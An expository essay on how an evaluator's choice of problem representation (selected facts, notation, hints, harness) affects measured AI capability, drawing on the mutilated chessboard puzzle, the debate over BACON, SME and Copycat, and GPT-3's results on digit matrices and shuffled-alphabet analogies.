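# How Much of a Measured AI Capability Comes From the Evaluator's Representation of the Problem

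## What a problem representation is and who can supply it

A problem representation is the set of facts, the notation and the possible actions given to whoever has to solve a problem. In a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the evaluator chooses most of the representation. "Evaluator" here means anyone who designs or runs the test, or who writes its instructions, tools or surrounding software. Their choices can change a score substantially even when the system stays the same, so a score of 70% alone is not enough to tell how much of the result is due to the system.

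### The mutilated chessboard

An 8 × 8 chessboard has two diagonally opposite corner squares removed. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62 squares?

Trying to solve this by laying dominoes takes a long time. The cut board has 108 pairs of neighbouring squares where a domino could lie, and a covering would need 31 of these pairs with no overlap. The solver learns little from failed attempts. The intact board has 12,988,816 different coverings, so bad luck seems the natural explanation when the last domino won't fit on the cut board.

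The colours let us prove, without laying any dominoes, that no covering exists. Each domino covers one black square and one white, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing two white corners leaves 32 black squares and only 30 white. The colours add nothing to the rules (a plain grid of the same shape can't be covered either), but they make it easy to count the right thing.

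In *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon tested how much a cue to the colouring helps people solve the mutilated checkerboard problem. They used four versions of the board, and those that stressed the difference between squares were easier to solve, according to 1cademy's *Mutilated checkerboard problem experiment* (2020). On one board, the words "bread" and "butter" replaced the colours. The cognitive scientist Vervaeke says in *Thinking and Reasoning Lecture 4* that this helped because people noticed that the two crucial corners carried the same word. People were more likely to find the solution when the cue was more conspicuous. The labels mostly directed their attention, since a careful solver could work out everything on the bread-and-butter board from a blank one.

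Another classic puzzle gives a sense of how big such effects can be. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it would burn normally. (The trick is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it.) Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, reports that everyone succeeded when the tacks lay outside the box, and 42.9% when the tacks were in it. That is the percentage three people out of seven would give, so Duncker's group may have been tiny. Two later psychologists, Glucksberg and Weisberg, showed people a picture of the same objects and varied only the printed labels:

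| Labels in the picture | Solved the problem | Used the box in their first solution |
|---|---|---|
| Box, tacks, candle and matches | 100% | 95% |
| None | 85% | 65% |
| Tacks only | 77.1% | 54.3% |

Comparing the labelled picture with the bare one is a simple ablation: remove one component of a test, or of a system, and see how far the score changes. The bottom row is the odd one. A single true label seems to have done slightly worse than no label at all, presumably because it encouraged people to see the box as part of the tacks. The gap in solution rates is small, and I wouldn't

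 lean on it alone, but the first attempts moved in the same direction.

Kaplan also built a small neural network to imitate these solvers, and it behaved in much the same way. The program stayed the same throughout, but its results changed with how Kaplan entered the problem. With "box" and "tacks" as separate inputs, the network reached a usable idea on its fourth try. With "box of tacks" as a single input, it took ten tries. When Kaplan entered that single input more strongly, the network produced eleven ideas and then stalled without a solution.

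### Translating the puzzle for a machine

Computer scientists had met this difficulty with the chessboard itself. McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, noted that the puzzle is easy to express in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The colouring proof is harder to translate into that language, and McCarthy conjectured that theorem-proving programs would find the problem very difficult. Logicians later confirmed this for one standard method, resolution, by proving that the work it requires on McCarthy's formulation grows exponentially with the size of the board.

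But suppose someone describes the board as a network, with a point for each square and a line between neighbours, and asks for a way to pair every point with a neighbour. Well-known algorithms can then quickly find a pairing or show that none exists, even for large boards. So whether the puzzle is hard for a computer depends a good deal on who does the formalisation, the translation from ordinary language into a notation that a program can process or check.

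McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, suggested calling a solution creative if it uses concepts absent from the problem's statement and the general knowledge around it. By that standard, an evaluator who mentions the colours of the squares when stating the mutilated chessboard problem has taken over the creative step. The word "chessboard" already implies colours, but most people at first dismiss them as irrelevant, and knowing that they matter is most of the solution. A similar worry contributed to a dispute in the 1990s over programs that seemed to discover scientific laws and draw analogies.

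### What an evaluator can supply

Most current tests concern language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply to the text they are given, called a prompt. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. A harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software that feeds the agent observations, gives it tools, keeps its history and carries out its actions. Evaluators can help or hinder a model in many ways through the prompt and the harness.

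Selecting the relevant facts is part of the help. A textbook exercise usually contains the numbers needed to solve it and few others, whereas someone facing a practical problem has to find them first. Notation is a separate choice, since the same chessboard can be presented as a photograph, a grid of characters, a list of coordinates or a formula. The possible actions are also a choice. An agent that can only place and remove dominoes can do little except search, while one that can also run code could count the squares of each colour.

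A representation also affects how much the solver has to remember. Fansher gave undergraduates and online workers the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs under fixed rules. Some worked on a computer display and others in their heads. More people finished with the display, but those who worked mentally needed fewer moves, so which representation is better depends on whether the evaluator counts completions or moves. For an agent, the harness determines how much of the history stays available. When a conversation grows too long, some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary so that work can continue. The agent loses whatever the summary omits unless it can look it up again.

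Strategy hints can be as vague as "look for a pattern" or as specific as "count the squares of each colour". Their effects do not simply add up. In *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, a study of 168 people working on a matchstick puzzle, each of two hints did little alone, but both together raised the solution rate. An evaluator who tried the hints one at a time might have discarded both. A hint transfers if it also raises scores on tasks its designer had not seen. "Look for a quantity that never changes" may well transfer, but "count the colours" is useful for relatively few problems.

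The required answer format is part of prompt framing, along with the wording, layout and examples in the text that a model receives. If the question is "Can the dominoes cover the board?", a model can answer correctly by a lucky guess. Adding "prove your answer" prevents this, while "show how to cover the board" wrongly implies that a covering exists. Evaluators often include a few solved examples, and some controlled studies suggest that these can help even when they are invalid. If so, they may help partly by showing what an answer should look like.

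Finally, the evaluator controls feedback. If a system can retry a yes-or-no question after being told its answer was wrong, it will get full marks on the second try.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

Performance is what a system did in one test, while capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, and it is hard to decide which conditions are suitable. Evaluators use the word elicitation for a deliberate effort to get a system to perform as well as it can. Under-elicitation occurs when a test suits the system so poorly that the score falls below what the system can do. For example, a model that loses marks because it can't make out a blurry diagram of the chessboard may still be able to reason well about dominoes.

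No sharp line separates elicitation from doing part of the task. Replacing a blurry diagram with a clean one looks like elicitation, at least if the test is meant to measure reasoning and not vision. Telling the model to compare the number of black and white squares looks like solving the puzzle for it. Labelling the squares "bread" and "butter" falls somewhere in between. It is useful to ask what the evaluator had to know to provide the help. Anyone can sharpen a picture without knowing the solution, but only someone who already has the proof knows that the colours matter.

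### Where a success can come from

A correct answer can draw on the evaluator's help, on knowledge the system absorbed in training, and on work it does during the test. People also combine prior knowledge with work on the problem. Bilalić, Graf, Vaci and colleagues (2019), in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, found that chess experts did better than other people on the mutilated chessboard problem. But the two groups did equally well on a puzzle about eight coins, where knowledge of chess is no use, as *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* notes. The experts' advantage on the chessboard problem therefore probably came from their knowledge of chess rather than from being better at puzzles in general.

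A language model's knowledge may include the answer itself. The philosopher Max Black published the chessboard puzzle in 1946 with a hint at the colouring solution, and *Scientific American* spread it in 1957, so a model's training text very probably contains the proof. Researchers who tested GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on problems adapted from psychology experiments faced the same difficulty, because the model might have trained on descriptions of those experiments. A correct answer to a plain prompt therefore rules out much of the evaluator's help but does not show that the model worked anything out.

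A solver can find a better representation during the test. As Vervaeke explains Kaplan and Simon's theory, solvers search for an answer within one formulation of the problem, and when that fails they search among formulations. One way to find a new formulation is to notice what stays the same across failed attempts. Every attempt that places 30 dominoes on the cut board leaves two squares of the same colour. A solver who works out the colouring from this pattern may give the same final answer, word for word, as one who got the colouring from a hint in the prompt.

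The contributions also depend on one another. A cue is worth most to a solver who can use it but would not have found it alone. The following scores, out of 100, are invented to show what this does to a comparison between two models:

| Invented scores | Plain representation | Rich representation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 |

B leads by 40 points with the plain representation but by only 5 with the rich one, because the rich representation adds 50 points to A's score and 15 to B's. So "the model's share" has no single value, and this would be true even if all four scores were free of measurement error.

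Suppose a company starts with model A and the plain representation, then changes both, and its score rises from 20 to 75. If it switched models first, the new model appears to have added 40 points and the representation 15. If it changed the representation first, the representation appears to have added 50 points and the model 5. Researchers can use a formula to divide the 55-point gain between the two changes, but they have to choose which formula to use.

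The four scores also don't show why the gap shrank. B may work out for itself what the rich representation gives A, in which case B's 40-point lead matters wherever problems come in plain form. Or A may reason about as well as B but have had trouble with the plain notation. Or faulty questions may keep any model from scoring much above 75, which would bring the two scores close together whatever the models' abilities. Choosing between these explanations requires looking at what the rich representation contained.

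## The dispute over BACON, the Structure-Mapping Engine and Copycat

In the late 1970s and the 1980s, researchers wrote several programs that seemed to do creative work. The BACON programs recovered laws of physics and chemistry from tables of numbers. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) found correspondences between situations as different as an atom and the solar system. In 1992 three critics argued that people had already done much of this work when they prepared the inputs. The critics favoured a program called Copycat, but its opponents soon made the same accusation against it.

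### How BACON arrives at Kepler's third law

According to Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, D³/P² has the same value for every planet, where D is the planet's mean distance from the sun and P is its period, the time it takes to orbit the sun once.

Pat Langley and Herbert Simon were among BACON's developers. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) explains how the program relates two columns of numbers. If both columns rise together, BACON divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If a column is constant or nearly constant, it reports a law. Each ratio or product becomes a new column, to which the program can apply the same rules.

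The table below does this for three planets, with distances in multiples of Earth's and periods in years. The periods come from Wolfram's *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (2019), and Jupiter's distance comes from a BACON table in Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery*.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
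| Jupiter | 5.199 | 11.863 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

BACON makes the discovery with one division and two multiplications. D and P both rise from Earth to Jupiter, so the program divides them to get D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², which is constant to two decimal places.

The first version of BACON used an even easier table of three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. The developers admitted that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law exactly. A later version, BACON.3, used figures for the six planets Kepler knew. It used the angle a planet covers each day (0.986 degrees for the Earth) instead of the period, so its constant was D³ multiplied by the square of that angle.

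With real measurements, someone also has to choose a tolerance. Jupiter's entry in the last column is really about 0.9986, so requiring every planet to agree with the Earth to within 0.1% would have ruled out Kepler's law on these numbers. A very loose tolerance could have let a wrong law through.

### The part of the discovery that came before the table

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that programs such as BACON leave out high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data at the level of concepts. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, whereas BACON received only the two relevant columns, the planets' distances and periods. Two columns give the program one pair to compare at the start. Ten would give it 45, and the useful quantities might not be among them. Kepler had earlier tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting regular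 solids, such as the cube, inside one another. A person who enters only distances and periods has ruled out that approach before the program starts.

This seems right but incomplete, because choosing the variables can't have been the only difficulty. BACON's developers listed Kepler's third law among the cases where a scientist first accepted a loose fit to essentially the right data. If so, Kepler was already comparing distances with periods when he got the formula wrong. BACON also built some of its own representation. Langley and Nordhausen (1986) say in *A Framework for Empirical Discovery* that most of its work consisted of defining new terms such as D³/P², which make a law easy to state. Langley (1979) reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that BACON.3 could discover and ignore irrelevant variables, although a person still had to list the variables to consider.

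The seriousness of the objection also depends on what BACON's developers claimed. In *The Search for Regularity*, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) wrote that they wanted methods sufficient for making discoveries and were not trying to explain historical details. In a 1987 book, the developers guessed that finding laws in data might take only 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. Neither statement suggests that they thought they had automated Kepler's work. But they also wrote, in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, that BACON.4 faced "the same sorts of empirical data" as eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physicists and chemists, and the 1987 book presented BACON as an explanation of historical discoveries.

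Heeffer checked the historical claim on another of BACON's successes, the law of refraction. Light bends when it passes from air into water, and the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the refracted angle is constant. BACON.4's table contained sines, not angles. The developers explained in a note that the program had no rules for considering trigonometric functions, so they "simply told the system to examine the sines". BACON.5 had the lengths of two sides of a triangle instead. Heeffer regards this as the same help in another form, because the ratio of those lengths is the sine. In the BACON.4 table as Heeffer prints it, three of the nine values listed as sines of the second angle cannot have been measured, because they are greater than 1 and no real angle has a sine that large.

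For centuries, scholars relied on Ptolemy's second-century table of refraction angles. Heeffer found that a simple quadratic formula fits it perfectly. For light passing from air into water, the formula is r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the incoming angle and r the refracted angle, both in degrees. At an incoming angle of 80 degrees, it gives Ptolemy's figure of 50, while the sine law gives about 48. An early version of BACON.5 could fit curves of this kind, so on the historical data it should have found the quadratic rather than the sine law.

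The perfect fit is suspicious because the values in Ptolemy's table follow such a regular pattern. Each time the incoming angle goes up by 10 degrees, the refracted angle goes up by half a degree less than it did before: 8, then 7.5, then 7, and so on. Ancient astronomers often built tables from steadily shrinking steps like these, and Heeffer thinks Ptolemy's table came from the same practice. So the historical "data" already contained a formula. A modern researcher must either correct the values, which brings the program closer to the accepted law, or pass on Ptolemy's mistake.

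In BACON.6, the user also had to tell the program which general forms a law could take. Langley and colleagues' examples include a quadratic and a form containing a sine. With refraction data, the user's choice of forms alone might determine which law the program found.

### Giving people the same columns

If the two columns contain most of the discovery, ordinary people should be able to finish it. Qin and Simon tested this with 14 people in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1989). They gave the participants data equivalent to Kepler's, without saying where the numbers came from or what the columns meant, and recorded them as they worked. Four found the law and a fifth came very close. The participants searched mainly among possible functions, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

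So the columns made Kepler's result reachable for people with no astronomical data beyond two lists of numbers. They did not make it trivial, because ten people failed. Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, wrote that any beginning physics student should be able to work out the law from BACON's input, which looks too harsh in light of this experiment. (With only 14 participants, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 58%.)

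The experiment supports the developers' claim that BACON's rules resemble what people do with a table. It is much weaker evidence about how people arrive at the right table. No second group received a larger set of astronomical records, so the experiment can't show how much it helped participants to have the data selected for them. The participants also knew they were looking for a law, which implied that one existed, whereas Kepler had no such assurance.

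### How the Structure-Mapping Engine compares an atom with the solar system

Similar questions apply to SME, which works with descriptions made of statements instead of numbers. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by matching relations between things, such as "attracts" or "causes", and mostly ignoring what the things look like. SME, a computer model of that theory from 1986, takes descriptions of two situations, the base (usually the more familiar one) and the target.

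Here is a small version of the comparison between the solar system and the atom as physicists pictured it in the 1910s:

| Solar system (base) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun's attraction causes the revolving | The nucleus's attraction causes the revolving |
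| The planet attracts the sun | |
| The revolving keeps the planet from falling into the sun | |
| The sun is yellow | |

The rows line up only to help the reader. SME receives two separate lists and has to find the pairs. The lists are in a formal notation, in which the top row would be attracts(sun, planet) and attracts(nucleus, electron). The word before the brackets is the predicate, and the items inside are its arguments.

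SME starts by pairing individual statements that have the same predicate, without yet checking whether the pairings are consistent with each other. These possible pairings are called match hypotheses. "The nucleus attracts the electron" is paired with both "the sun attracts the planet" and "the planet attracts the sun". The nucleus corresponds to the sun in the first pairing and to the planet in the second. "The sun is yellow" isn't paired with anything.

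Two constraints then remove the contradictions. The one-to-one constraint allows each item to correspond to at most one item on the other side, so the nucleus can't be both the sun and the planet in the same interpretation. Parallel connectivity requires that if two statements correspond, their arguments correspond too. Once SME pairs the two "causes" statements, it has to pair the two attractions inside them, the two revolutions, and then the objects, so the sun goes with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.

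SME now has one cluster of pairings that covers the attraction, the revolving and the causal link between them, and another that contains only the planet's pull on the sun. The larger cluster scores higher because SME ranks connected systems of relations above isolated matches, a preference called systematicity. The program then merges compatible clusters, starting with the highest-scoring. This avoids searching every possible combination, which would take far too long for large descriptions.

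The last step is to draw candidate inferences. If a statement about the base connects to the matched system but has no counterpart in the target, SME proposes one. Here it would propose that revolving keeps the electron from falling into the nucleus. That inference is natural, but it was a famous problem for physicists because, by the physics of the time, a revolving electron should radiate away its energy and spiral inward. SME can't detect the problem because nobody included radiation in the lists. Gentner and her colleagues treat these inferences as guesses that need checking.

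### Did the descriptions contain the analogy?

Much of the atom analogy is present before SME starts. Both lists use the predicate "attracts", and both name the attracting body before the body it attracts. If the atom list had instead contained drawn-to(electron, nucleus), a physicist would see the same fact, but SME's first step would find no identical predicate and would need some way to rewrite the statement.

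Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, themselves give an example of this sensitivity. SME can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if the sentences are encoded as louder(Fred, Gina) and bigger(Bruno, Peewee), but it can if both encodings use a general "greater" relation, applied to loudness in one and to size in the other. Forbus and colleagues present this as a strength because SME can match loudness with size without anyone linking the two in advance, but a person or another program must already have chosen the general relation.

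Chalmers and his co-authors complained that such programs used very small representations in which someone had already selected the relevant information. Desai (1997), in a reply also titled *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, explains why this is hard to avoid. One of SME's standard examples compares heat flowing from coffee to an ice cube with water flowing through a pipe, and the analogy works only if heat is represented as an object that can move. For "coffee is like a drug", heat should be represented as a property of the coffee, which SME can ignore. Whoever describes the coffee therefore seems to need to know in advance which comparison SME will make.

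Chalmers and colleagues also rejected the obvious remedy of writing another program to perceive the world and supply the descriptions. They argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition "even in principle", so no independent representation module could solve this problem for a program like SME.

In an experiment that illustrates their point, people compared a drawing of an ambiguous figure, which had something like a hand, with one of two other figures. They said that both figures had three prongs when the other figure had three, and that both had four when it had four. A module that had to finish describing the ambiguous figure before the comparison began would have no way to determine how many prongs to report.

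### The reply from SME's developers

Forbus and colleagues made three replies to the charge that SME's inputs were tailored. The inputs typically included irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so the program had to select the winning interpretation from many candidates. Some inputs were large, and in several projects other programs had computed many of the descriptions.

The water-flow example shows what a misleading match is. Water flows from a beaker to a small vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. The description also states that the beaker is wider. When SME compares this with hot coffee and an ice cube, it can pair the difference in temperature with either the difference in pressure or the difference in width. It rejects the width because that fact has no connection to the flow. The example answers the crudest version of the charge, that the input contains only the answer.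 It is weaker against Desai's version, because the same person usually wrote both the distractions and the useful facts, in a notation that suited both.

The more impressive evidence is PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that used SME as one component. In one run it received a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick into cold water. PHINEAS had no theory of heat. It first used a separate simulator to try to explain the changes with the physical theories it had, but failed. It then searched a library of explained examples for similar behaviour and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal.

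SME matched the two behaviours, pairing temperature with pressure, and carried the explanation from one to the other. This produced a new process, which PHINEAS labelled PROCESS-1 and a physicist would call heat flow. The process had gaps. Liquid needs a path to flow along, but the brick's description didn't include one. PHINEAS filled this gap using its general knowledge that a path is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid is in contact with it. After several rounds of matching and filling in, it ran the simulator again to check whether the new process explained the original temperatures.

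Forbus and colleagues call this a solid refutation of the claim that a general matching program can't help to build flexible representations. They seem to be right on that point, because PHINEAS began with a description that lacked a theory of heat and ended with one that had it, and the simulator had been developed independently and used in other projects.

People still gave PHINEAS a lot of help. It started from a description of the brick's behaviour in suitable qualitative terms, and its library contained an example of liquid flow under a similar heading. Forbus and colleagues thought the library search, which relied on a specialised indexing vocabulary, was the least psychologically plausible part. But including liquid flow somewhere in a library gives the program a much vaguer hint than supplying a description of heat written to match liquid flow.

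They also compared the size of a PHINEAS problem with one of Copycat's:

| | Copycat, one letter problem | PHINEAS, one heat problem |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 9 | 11 |
| Relations between them | 15 | 88 |
| Relational predicates available in the whole system | 26 | 174 |

These counts refute the complaint that SME works only with tiny descriptions. They don't show whether someone tailored the descriptions, since 88 relations can be chosen as carefully as 15.

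On the claim about principle, Forbus and colleagues pointed out that physiologists have learned a great deal by studying the lungs and the circulation as separate, interacting systems, even though each depends completely on the other. A program can likewise alternate between building a representation and using it. It could describe the ambiguous figure as having some bumps, compare it with the three-pronged figure, and then go back to check whether three of the bumps could count as prongs.

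This is a good answer to "even in principle". Chalmers and colleagues had a strong case that a description can depend on the comparison, but it doesn't follow that a single process must both describe and compare. In PHINEAS, two processes take turns. Their practical warning still holds: a test that supplies a finished description and runs only the matching step leaves out the work the other process would have done.

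### Copycat and its own hand-built parts

Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter developed Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, how should aabbcc change? A very literal answer is aabbcd, which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Many people would prefer aabbdd, because they see aabbcc as three pairs and change the last pair.

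Copycat starts with a sparse description of the strings and adds to it using many small procedures called codelets. Some codelets detect that b follows a, or that two neighbouring c's form a group. Others create tentative correspondences, for example between the single c in abc and the pair cc. Others generate candidate rules for the change, such as "replace the last letter with its successor". Chance partly determines which codelets run, and these tasks overlap in time, so a promising correspondence can change how the program groups the letters.

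To reach aabbdd, Copycat has to let the concept "letter" "slip" into "group", so that the rule about the last letter becomes a rule about the last group. When it compares abc with cba, "successor" can slip into "predecessor". A number called the temperature controls how freely these slips happen. It starts high and generally falls as the program settles on an interpretation. If the program gets stuck, the temperature can jump back up, and Copycat discards part of its description and tries again.

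This is much closer than SME's matching step to what a solver does when an initial view of a puzzle fails. But Copycat's designers also built a great deal into it. Forbus and colleagues counted 24 types of codelet and 41 permitted slippages. The designers had also set by hand how easily each pair of linked concepts could slip and how resistant each concept was to slipping. Forbus and colleagues saw no constraint on these numbers except the wish to make Copycat "work in an appealing way", and said this was the same hand-tailoring that Copycat's defenders condemned in SME.

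Copycat doesn't perceive letters in any ordinary sense either, because it receives their identities and positions but not their shapes. It therefore can't detect that b and p are alike when flipped. Hofstadter had complained that SME contains no information about heat or water beyond the pattern of statements containing those labels. Forbus and colleagues accepted that this was true of some of SME's examples, but replied that it was equally true of Copycat's letters.

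They also proposed a problem that crosses domains. If abc changes to abd, should "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? SME could choose Mars if it had facts about the order of the letters and the planets' distances from the sun. Copycat's designers would have to add, in advance, a link between alphabetical order and distance from the sun. This is an advantage for SME, though it would again need the facts about letters and planets in compatible forms.

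Copycat's designers set up its concepts once for all letter strings, and the program could then take strings they had never seen. Someone who writes a new pair of descriptions for each SME problem, however, could build the answer into each pair. Fixed settings are therefore easier to trust, provided the test includes problems that the designers didn't use while adjusting them. If they adjusted the settings until their favourite examples came out well, success on those examples is weak evidence of a more general ability.

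### Understanding an analogy and thinking of one

Morrison and Dietrich thought the two camps were largely arguing about different things. They described SME's approach to analogy as horizontal, because it looks for a process common to analogies in every subject, and Copycat's as vertical, because it follows one narrow kind of analogy from its raw materials upward. In their account, SME explains how someone understands an analogy after hearing it, and Copycat is closer to explaining how someone produces a new one.

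On this reading, the complaint about hand-written descriptions largely does not apply to SME. A person who hears "the atom is like the solar system" already has the two subjects and needs only to work out how they correspond. Morrison and Dietrich thought the complaint did apply to BACON, because its developers had presented it as a model of discovery. Forbus and colleagues argued similarly in 1998. They said they had never claimed that SME discovers the atom analogy, since a discoverer would first have to think of the solar system.

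Desai disagreed. To understand "life is a journey", a listener has to decide which facts about lives and journeys matter. The facts that suit this sentence are unlikely to suit "life is a bed of roses". Someone who supplies the right facts in the right form has already done most of the understanding.

Desai's objection seems correct, but the distinction remains, because being told which two things to compare helps less than being told which facts about them to compare. Someone who thinks up the atom analogy has to recall the solar system, select the relevant facts and match them. A listener doesn't have to recall the solar system but still has to select and match the facts. SME is given two lists of facts that have already been selected, so it only has to match them.

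### Where SME's inputs come from now

Gentner and Forbus (2025) concede that people wrote most of SME's inputs by hand in earlier research. They say that over the past two decades SME has mostly worked on descriptions that other systems computed independently, including vision and language systems. One of these, CogSketch, works out relations such as "above", "touching" and "inside" from drawings, and SME then compares the results.

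The combination scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. CogSketch uses the same kinds of description for geometric analogies and odd-one-out puzzles, so the descriptions are much less likely to be tailored to a single answer than in the early examples. But the designers still chose the vocabulary of relations, and for some stimuli a person draws the sketch or copies the shapes from a slide.

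This history gives some support to each side of the 1990s dispute. Chalmers and colleagues had predicted that rigid, hand-coded representations would prove a dead end, and SME's developers did largely move away from them. But SME remained a separate matching program inside larger systems. Chalmers and colleagues had argued that matching was inseparable from building representations, and that a design that separated them could not lead to an adequate model of the mind.

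### Selection, encoding and tailoring

People always build part of the representation, so it helps to ask separately who selected the facts and who encoded them. For Kepler's law, BACON's developers made the crucial selection by supplying distances and periods. For refraction, the angles were an obvious thing to measure, and the crucial help was encoding them as sines. One can test for help with selection by adding plausible but useless facts, and for help with encoding by stating the same facts in another notation.

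Someone may also have tailored the encoding to the answer, even when a program produces it. A program that its author adjusted on one puzzle may fit that puzzle as closely as a handwritten description does. However, a person who describes a hundred situations without knowing which ones will be compared can't easily build in any particular analogy. When language models take analogy tests, it likewise matters a good deal whether the person who turned the puzzles into text had the solutions in mind.

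## Visual puzzles rewritten as digits and text

Each problem in Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test that SME took using CogSketch, is a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing. GPT-3 accepted only text, so it couldn't take the test in this form. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) wrote similar problems in digits, called Digit Matrices, and gave them to GPT-3 and 40 university students. GPT-3 scored higher than the average student. How far this result applies to Raven's test depends on how much of that test's difficulty lies in turning drawings into digits.

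### One puzzle in shapes and in digits

Here is an invented puzzle in both forms. The first digit in each cell stands for the shape (5 for a circle, 8 for a square, 6 for a triangle) and the second for the number of shapes.

| Shapes | | | Digits | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ● | ■ ■ | ▲ ▲ ▲ | [5 1] | [8 2] | [6 3] |
| ■ | ▲ ▲ | ● ● ● | [8 1] | [6 2] | [5 3] |
| ▲ | ● ● | ? | [6 1] | [5 2] | ? |

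Two rules determine the missing cell. Every row has the same three shapes in a different order, and the number of shapes in each cell goes up by one from left to right. The answer is three squares, or [8 3].

A solver who starts from the drawings first has to find the objects by deciding which marks belong together, then separate attributes such as shape, size, shading and number. The solver also has to ignore irrelevant details, such as three triangles forming a line in one cell and a cluster in another. Whoever writes the digits has already done this work. The digits also make it clear what to compare, because in problems with several rules Webb and colleagues gave each rule its own position in the cell, so that the left digit followed one rule and the right digit another. GPT-3 still had to find and apply the rules, which was roughly the task BACON faced once it had its columns.

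Webb and colleagues acknowledged this, describing the inputs as "already parsed and disentangled". Although the best student got everything right, GPT-3 did better than the students overall. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times theirs when solvers had to write the missing cell and 6.27 times theirs when solvers could choose from a list. If the students had scored 50%, those odds ratios would correspond to about 65% and 86% for GPT-3.

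The main defence of the digits is that people made errors at about the same rate on the Digit Matrices as an earlier group of 80 had on Raven's drawings. This suggests that the digits kept the part that people find hard. But people find objects in a simple drawing almost without effort, so removing that step would hardly change their scores, even if it made the problems much easier for a machine. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) is more sceptical. It cites a 2023 experiment in which language models did poorly on visual matrices until the researchers put the shapes, colours and positions into words, and argues that an encoding that helps so much must solve part of the problem.

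GPT-3 also depended heavily on how the digits were laid out. Some problems used a logical rule, such as "one cell contains every digit from the other two". When the matching digits no longer lined up in the same positions, the odds of a correct answer fell to about half for the students (an odds ratio of 0.52) and to about a seventeenth for GPT-3 (0.06). Webb and colleagues treat this as a similarity between GPT-3 and people, since both did worse, but GPT-3's much larger drop seems at least as important.

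### Shuffled alphabets

The same study included letter-string puzzles like Copycat's, and GPT-3 beat 57 students on those too. Critics focused on these puzzles because GPT-3 might have learned from websites that discuss them.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, made two changes they thought would be rare in training text. They put the alphabet in a random order, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and they made letters move two places instead of one. If x y l k changes to x y l b, what should t n j r change to? The last letter moved two places along the new alphabet, from k to b, so r should become a, giving t n j a.

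GPT-3 now got fewer than 10% right on four of the six problem types. It stayed near its original level on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which require only letters already in the string. Hodel and West also gave the problems to 121 students, whose scores stayed high throughout, and concluded that GPT-3's earlier success probably came from its training data.

Problems like these are often called counterfactual tasks, a term from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), which used arithmetic in base 9 as one example. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the unfamiliar version as on the familiar one, provided the unfamiliar version is no harder in some other respect. Hodel and West checked that GPT-3 could handle a shuffled alphabet when letters moved only one place, and it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one problem type.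 That is a low bar, because a model that has lost up to 70% of its accuracy may already be struggling with the new alphabet itself.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) pursued the same objection with GPT-3 and GPT-4 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. (Melanie Mitchell helped develop Copycat.) They too found that altering the problems lowered the models' performance much more than people's.

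### Counting, code and room to reason

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the Digit Matrices were new, so GPT-3 can't have memorised them. They also argued that letter-string problems with a shuffled alphabet test counting as well as analogy. A solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list of 26, and language models of the time were known to be bad at counting items in a list.

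They tested this with two versions of GPT-4, one that could write and run code and one that couldn't. Without code, it did much worse than people. With code, its error counts imply 40 correct answers out of 60 when letters moved one place and 30 out of 60 when they moved two. These scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the roughly 200 people who tried the same kinds of problem. A second, previously unpublished shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same results.

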